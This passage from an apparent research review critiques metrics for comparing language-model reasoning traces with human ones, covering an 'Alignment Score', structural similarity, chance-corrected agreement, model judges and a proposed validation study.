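The divergence is about 0.06, so the model scores 94. That is high, even though the most uncertain link comes first in one chain and last in the other.

A more basic problem is that the formulas compare steps only within the same chain, although the paper describes the method as comparing each generated step with its counterpart in the reference. Two chains about unrelated subjects can therefore score 100 if their uncertainty follows the same pattern.

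Entropy also doesn't distinguish between entailment and contradiction. If the inference model gives one relation a probability of 0.90 and the others 0.05 each, the entropy is 0.57 whichever relation is most likely. This is a serious weakness because a chain whose conclusion contradicts its first step can score as well as one whose conclusion follows from it.

The formulas also don't match the reported scores for the shortest chains. A chain with only two statements has one pair, whose share is always 1, so the formula gives every such chain 100. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this case carries no information about structure, yet they report average scores of 75 to 82 for it. Their calculation must therefore include something that the formulas leave out.

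### What the Alignment Score adds to accuracy

Wang and colleagues tested eight models on 1,024 multiple-choice science questions from ScienceQA and ARC-Challenge (which is unrelated to Chollet's puzzles). They divided the questions equally between reasoning chains of one, two, three and four steps. Models also wrote the reference chains, and people then selected the ones that were correct and well structured. "Human-preferred" therefore means that people approved the chain, not that anyone reasoned that way, and the comparison includes no think-aloud data.

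The prompt gave each model a worked example with a reference chain and told it to solve a new question in the same style, with exactly the same number of steps. A high score may partly reflect how well the model followed this instruction. If the chain in the example is also the one used for scoring, as the paper seems to say, the score compares traces of different items. Nwadike and colleagues object to fixing the number of steps at all, because a solver who is searching for an answer needs more steps on harder items. The requirement also rules out most think-alouds, because the number of false starts H will make can't be set in advance.

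Average scores ranged from 76.0 for Falcon-7B to 84.0 for DeepSeek-R1. Across the eight models, these averages correlated at 0.88 with scores on MATH, a mathematics test, and almost as strongly with two other tests of knowledge and reasoning. The correlation with MATH is about the same (0.89) without the two extreme models. But the scores differ much less than the models' abilities do, as the results for three-step questions show.

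| Model | Accuracy | Alignment Score |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 23.0% | 73.4 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 59.8% | 77.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 75.6% | 79.2 |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 78.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 98.9% | 86.9 |

Falcon does no better than random guessing among four options and GPT-4o is nearly always right, yet their scores differ by only 5.4 points. Scores for a single model's chains typically vary by more than that, with a standard deviation of about 13 points, so one chain's score is weak evidence of which model wrote it.

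Wang and colleagues tested whether the Alignment Score measures more than accuracy, which researchers could measure by counting right answers. For each question, they sampled several chains, found the most common answer, and picked the chain with the highest score among those that gave it. Compared with ordinary majority voting, this raised the average score by 7.66 points but accuracy by only 0.38 percentage points. Chains with the same answer evidently vary a good deal in score, so the score measures something besides accuracy.

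It's less clear that the selected chains are better reasoned. A model judge rated them slightly higher than ordinary chains for coherence (8.69 out of 10, against 8.54) and readability (8.45 against 8.23). In direct comparisons for coherence, it preferred the selected chains 28.5% of the time and the ordinary ones 12.0% of the time, and the rest were ties. But a readable chain can be unsound, and the judge's prompt had a slot for the name of the method behind each chain, so the judging may not have been blind.

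Choosing chains by Alignment Score alone beat majority voting by an average of 0.57 points of accuracy. For DeepSeek-R1, the strongest model, it gave 96.5%, below the 98.9% from a single chain. A more direct test would take only chains with right answers, have people check the steps, and see whether the unsound chains score lower. Until someone does that, the Alignment Score has not been shown to help find right answers with bad reasons. Wang and colleagues warn against treating a high score as a guarantee of truth, accuracy or safety, and note that the score may favour some styles over equally valid ones.

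### Comparing what the steps contain

Another general method does compare the steps of two traces. Sun, Mei and colleagues (2026) developed it in *Same Answer, Different Reasons* to test whether models give the same reasoning in different languages. They asked six models questions in seven languages and compared traces only when both answers were correct.

The method turns sentences into vectors and uses their similarity to score each pair of steps from 0 to 1. Each step is then matched with its best partner in the other trace. If $A_{ij}$ is the score for step $i$ of one trace and step $j$ of the other, and the traces have $t_a$ and $t_b$ steps, the structural similarity is

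$$S = \frac{2PR}{P+R}, \qquad P = \frac{1}{t_a}\sum_i \max_j A_{ij}, \qquad R = \frac{1}{t_b}\sum_j \max_i A_{ij}$$

Several steps can share a partner, and the formula ignores the order of the steps, which is scored separately. This makes the result largely independent of wording, step size and order.

Structural similarity ranged from 0.50 to 0.63, depending on the model and the question set. The simpler method, which turns each whole response into a single vector, gave 0.77 to 0.86. The two scales aren't directly comparable, so Sun and colleagues also compared rankings. Of the response pairs in the top quarter by whole-response similarity, 52.1% to 67.3% were outside the top quarter by structural similarity. That figure would be 75% if the two measures were unrelated, so they overlap only modestly. In blind tests on two language pairs, bilingual annotators' judgements agreed with structural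 similarity but not with the whole-response measure.

That is good evidence against comparing whole responses, but a single bad step still barely lowers structural similarity. Suppose two 20-step traces match except at one step, where one solver makes a mistake that invalidates the argument. If that step gets no credit, structural similarity falls only from 1 to 0.95. A different but valid method could lower it far more. Sun and colleagues sensibly treat low similarity as a sign of divergence rather than failure.

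### The other candidates

An element profile records what share of a trace goes to each kind of activity, such as planning, calculating or checking. Researchers usually measure a model's effort by the length of its trace, which they compare with people's solution times or success rates. The table compares these two measures and three others with the requirements that concern the traces.

| Measure | Ignores wording, step size and order? | Accepts other valid methods? | Reacts to one unsound step? | Main reason |
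|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding similarity | Partly | No | Barely | Steps on the same topic have similar vectors even if one is wrong |
| Edit distance | Only if the codes do | No | Barely | A fatal mistake costs no more than a harmless change |
| Element profile | Mostly | Often | No | A wrong calculation is still a calculation |
| Effort | Mostly | Yes | No | Length and time reflect difficulty, not reasons |
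| Model judge | If told to | Usually | Sometimes | A correct answer can make the judge overlook a flaw |

Designers can give some edits a higher cost than others, but then they have to decide which differences matter. *CUE-R* (2026), a method for studying models that answer questions from retrieved documents, does this openly. In its simplified form, the difference between two traces is

$$0.5 \times \text{difference in documents} + 0.3 \times \text{change of answer} + 0.2 \times \text{change in confidence}$$

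If two traces have the same confidence, they are 0.5 apart when they give the same answer but use entirely different documents, and only 0.3 apart when they use the same documents but give different answers. This weighting may suit a study of how models use documents, but a hospital comparing diagnoses would probably want a difference in answers to count for more than a difference in documents.

A model's effort on an item can be measured by the length of its reasoning trace. Even a close match with human effort would show only that people and models find the same items hard, as with the silent and speaking solvers of the 24 puzzle. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) found that DeepSeek-R1 wrote longer traces on items that people more often got wrong, even after controlling for the type of item and another model's outputs. In *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026),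 the length of Gemini-3's traces correlated at 0.50 with how much people's judgements varied, but no model's trace length correlated with people's response times at more than 0.25.

### Correcting for chance and for disagreement among people

Any of these scores is hard to read by itself. If a person and a model score 0.62, that could be close to the level that two people reach, or close to what unrelated traces would get. Researchers can correct for both:

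$$\text{corrected agreement} = \frac{s_{\text{human-model}} - s_{\text{different items}}}{s_{\text{human-human}} - s_{\text{different items}}}$$

The baseline is the average score for traces of different items, which can't agree on the item's reasoning. The human–human score is the human ceiling. In an invented example, a person and a model score 0.62 on the same item, two people score 0.70, and traces of different items score 0.50:

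$$\frac{0.62 - 0.50}{0.70 - 0.50} = 0.6$$

The model therefore reaches 60% of the above-baseline agreement that two people reach. Dividing 0.62 by 0.70 without subtracting the baseline would have given 89%. The formula works like Cohen's kappa, except that agreement between people replaces perfect agreement at the top of the scale.

Sun and colleagues use a similar correction for each sentence. They take their baseline from traces of different questions and their ceiling from sentences and their translations, so the ceiling doesn't allow for disagreement among people. *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* uses a human–human baseline, but for likelihood ratings rather than traces. Pooling all the models' ratings brought them closer to people's, but people's ratings were still closer to each other's.

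The correction needs data that many studies don't collect. Borchers and colleagues used 10,000 random reshufflings to test whether giving GPT-4.1 more context brought its utterances closer to students'. We can't apply the correction to their results because there is no score for pairs of students.

Even with the right data, small errors in the scores can change the corrected value substantially. If the human–model and human–human scores in the example could each be off by 0.02, the corrected value could be anywhere from 0.45 to 0.78. If the human–human score were only 0.54 and the human–model score 0.52, the same errors would allow any value from 0 to 2.

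A low ceiling can also produce absurd results. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people judged which of two arguments was more persuasive. Pairs of people agreed 56.0% of the time, while a model judge agreed with the majority 72.0% of the time. With a chance level of 50%, the corrected value would be (0.72 − 0.50) ÷ (0.56 − 0.50), or about 3.7. Comparing the model with a majority is part of the problem, and it also slightly favoured the models on moral verdicts. Researchers should therefore compare the model with one person at a time.

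That doesn't remove the problem completely. Suppose 70% of people solve an item by one method and 30% by another, and a pair of traces scores 1 if the methods match and 0 if they don't. Two people match 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), but a model that always uses the common method matches a person 70% of the time. With a baseline of 0, the model's corrected agreement is about 1.2 (0.7 / 0.58), although it shows none of the variety in people's methods.

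Each kind of pair should have its own baseline, because style can also make traces look alike. Two people thinking aloud both hesitate and leave sentences unfinished, so their traces may seem similar even on different items. If the baseline were 0.56 for two people and 0.50 for a person and a model, the model's margin would be 0.12 and the people's 0.14, and the corrected value would rise from 0.6 to 0.86.

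This kind of correction stretches and shifts the scale for an item but keeps the traces in the same order, so it can't fix a score that ignores what matters. If the original score puts B closer to people than A because B happened to use a more popular first step, B will still be ahead after the correction.

### Does the task decide which steps are the same?

There is a more general argument that no score can be independent of the task. Measuring agreement between steps requires a rule for which steps count as the same. Any two steps are alike in some ways and different in others, so the rule has to specify which differences matter, and that depends on the task.

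The order of H's two subtractions doesn't matter in the puzzle. In a chemistry laboratory, "add the acid to the water" and "add the water to the acid" also differ only in order, but the second can make hot acid splash out of the container. A rule for comparing reasoning across both tasks therefore can't always ignore order or always count it.

Whether two steps agree also depends on the purpose of the comparison, even on a single item. The steps 9 ÷ 3 = 3 and 6 − 3 = 3 agree for someone checking only the results. In the 24 puzzle, they differ because they leave different numbers to work with. A teacher who wants to know whether a pupil can divide would also treat them as different, because only the first uses division.

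Computer scientists face much the same problem when they ask whether two programs use the same algorithm. Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008), in *When are two algorithms the same?*, argue that no suitable definition of sameness exists for programs in general. *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm* proposes definitions but calls the choice "really a subjective decision". The ­strictest definition would make every program its own algorithm, while the loosest would treat all programs that do the same job as one algorithm, even quicksort and mergesort, which sort lists in different ways.

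A paper with almost the same title, *When are two algorithms the same?* (2025), tries to avoid the choice by replacing a yes-or-no answer with a distance. The distance depends on the chain of changes needed to turn one program into the other without altering what it computes. This is attractive for comparing H with A, since two sound methods can be near or far apart. But it can't compare a sound method with a shortcut, because the two give different answers for 1, 3, 6 and 100, and no chain of changes that preserves every answer can connect them.

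Deciding whether two algorithms or steps are the same becomes more manageable within a fixed domain. *On algorithmic equivalence of instruction sequences for computing bit string functions* (2014) considers only programs that turn strings of 0s and 1s of one fixed length into strings of another. For these programs, its definition captures the ordinary idea of "the same algorithm" reasonably well. In search graphs for the 24 puzzle, two steps are the same if they lead from the same numbers to the same numbers.

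Soundness also depends on the domain. According to Nwadike and colleagues, a step is valid only under the rules of a given problem domain, and a score that uses none of those rules can't show whether a step breaks them.

The argument doesn't apply to measures that never match steps, such as effort or the Alignment Score. These measures don't require deciding whether two steps are the same because they don't use the steps' content, which is also why they miss unsound steps.

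### Can a model judge supply the missing knowledge?

The best reply to this argument is that a capable language model already contains knowledge about acids, arithmetic and much else. Researchers could give it any item and two traces, and ask whether the reasoning is the same. Its judgment would still depend on knowledge of the task, but researchers could use the same procedure for every task without writing rules for each one.

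Recent model judges can apply a clear criterion very well. *Thinking Inertia* (2026) examines models that keep reasoning when told not to. Five people and two model judges labeled whether each of 600 outputs contained an explicit inference. On average, the people's labels matched GPT-5.5's 98.8% of the time and Claude Opus 4.8's 96.7% of the time. In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), two researchers and a model judge read 100 traces and decided whether the model that produced each one had mainly tried to solve the problem or concluded that it was unsolvable. The judge's kappa with each researcher was 0.94, and the researchers' kappa with each other was 0.96.

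In both studies, however, researchers had already chosen what to look for. "Did the model try to solve the problem?" is a much narrower question than "Is this the same reasoning?" A judge asked the second question about H and A could reasonably answer yes, because both make two factors of 24 and multiply them, or no, because they use different factors. Researchers can settle this by telling the judge which differences to count, but that is a task-specific choice, which the judge was supposed to make unnecessary.

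Judges are also less reliable when they have to assess whether a step is sound. In earlier experiments, graders accepted much more bad reasoning when the final answer was right, and this comparison is meant for traces that combine the two. Hiding the answer should help, but the trace often reveals it. Where explicit checks aren't possible, Nwadike and colleagues accept rubric-based judging as a fallback, but treat it as weaker evidence.

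The reply therefore refutes the claim that every task needs its own hand-built metric. It doesn't show that researchers can measure agreement without deciding what matters in the task, or that a judge's score of 0.6 means the same in ethics as in arithmetic. Researchers can test whether a judge's decisions are good enough.

### A study that could settle the matter

A useful general score should predict which solvers will fail when a shortcut stops working. For example, if two solvers both answer correctly for 1, 3, 6 and 9, the score for their traces should help predict which of them will wrongly answer "yes" for 1, 3, 6 and 100.

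*Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (Yang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) provides a good model for such a test, although its score doesn't measure agreement. The score is meant to identify which reasoning traces make the best training material for a "student" model. Each piece of text in a trace has a rank among the student's predicted continuations and a surprisal, which is higher when the student assigns the text a lower probability. The score is the average rank divided by the average surprisal, and lower is better. It favours text that the student wouldn't usually write but still ranks near the top of its predictions.

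They then trained five student models on traces from 11 teacher models and tested the students on mathematics. The strength of the correlation between the score and the students' results averaged 0.86. The teachers' own accuracy predicted these results poorly. DeepSeek-R1 scored 91.1% and Qwen-3-8B 82.5%, but the smallest student reached 29.6% after learning from DeepSeek-R1 and 34.2% after learning from Qwen-3-8B.

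A study of agreement in reasoning could follow the same pattern.

1. Give people and models the same items from several tasks, and record their traces.
2. Keep the traces that end in a right answer, and score each one against traces from a separate group of people.
3. After all the original items, give every solver variants that separate a likely shortcut from a sound method, along with equally hard controls that don't.
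4. Test whether the scores predict who fails the variants but passes the controls.

The variants have to come last because a puzzle with a 100 in it could alert people that they must use every number. The researchers should also choose the score's settings using some tasks, then test the score on others without changing those settings. Otherwise they might only show that a score can be tuned to each task.

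The study would also have to allow for how good each solver is in general. These invented results for 1,000 traces show why.

| Solvers | Failed variants, high-scoring traces | Failed variants, low-scoring traces |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 40 of 400 (10%) | 10 of 100 (10%) |
| Weak | 40 of 100 (40%) | 160 of 400 (40%) |
| All | 80 of 500 (16%) | 170 of 500 (34%) |

A low score seems to double the risk of failure across all solvers, but it makes no difference among strong solvers alone or weak solvers alone. The score only reflects which solvers are strong, which the researchers could have learned by counting right answers. The Alignment Score's correlation with other tests does not rule out that it, too, only reflects which solvers are strong.

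To separate the two effects, researchers could estimate the probability $q$ that a solver fails a variant from several factors at once:

$$\log\frac{q}{1-q} = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{accuracy} + \beta_2\,\text{difficulty} + \beta_3\,\text{trace length} + \beta_4\,\text{score}$$

Accuracy here is measured on other items. If including the score improves predictions for new solvers on new tasks, it provides information beyond accuracy, difficulty and length. A task-specific metric should go through the same test to show how much information researchers lose by using a general one.

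Moral questions would need a different outcome because they have no agreed label. For the broken promise to drive a friend to hospital, a variant could remove the promise and keep the harm. Solvers who called the act wrong only because of the promise should change their verdict, and those who cited the harm should not. A good agreement score would predict which solvers change their verdicts together.

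That kind of outcome would also be useful for puzzles, because a score might accurately measure resemblance to people and still not predict failure. If many people also forget the 100, a model that reasons like them will get a high score and still fail the variant. The researchers should therefore record whether each model fails the same variants as the people its traces resemble, and whether it gives the same wrong answers. A score that predicts shared mistakes but not failure in general would measure agreement but not soundness.
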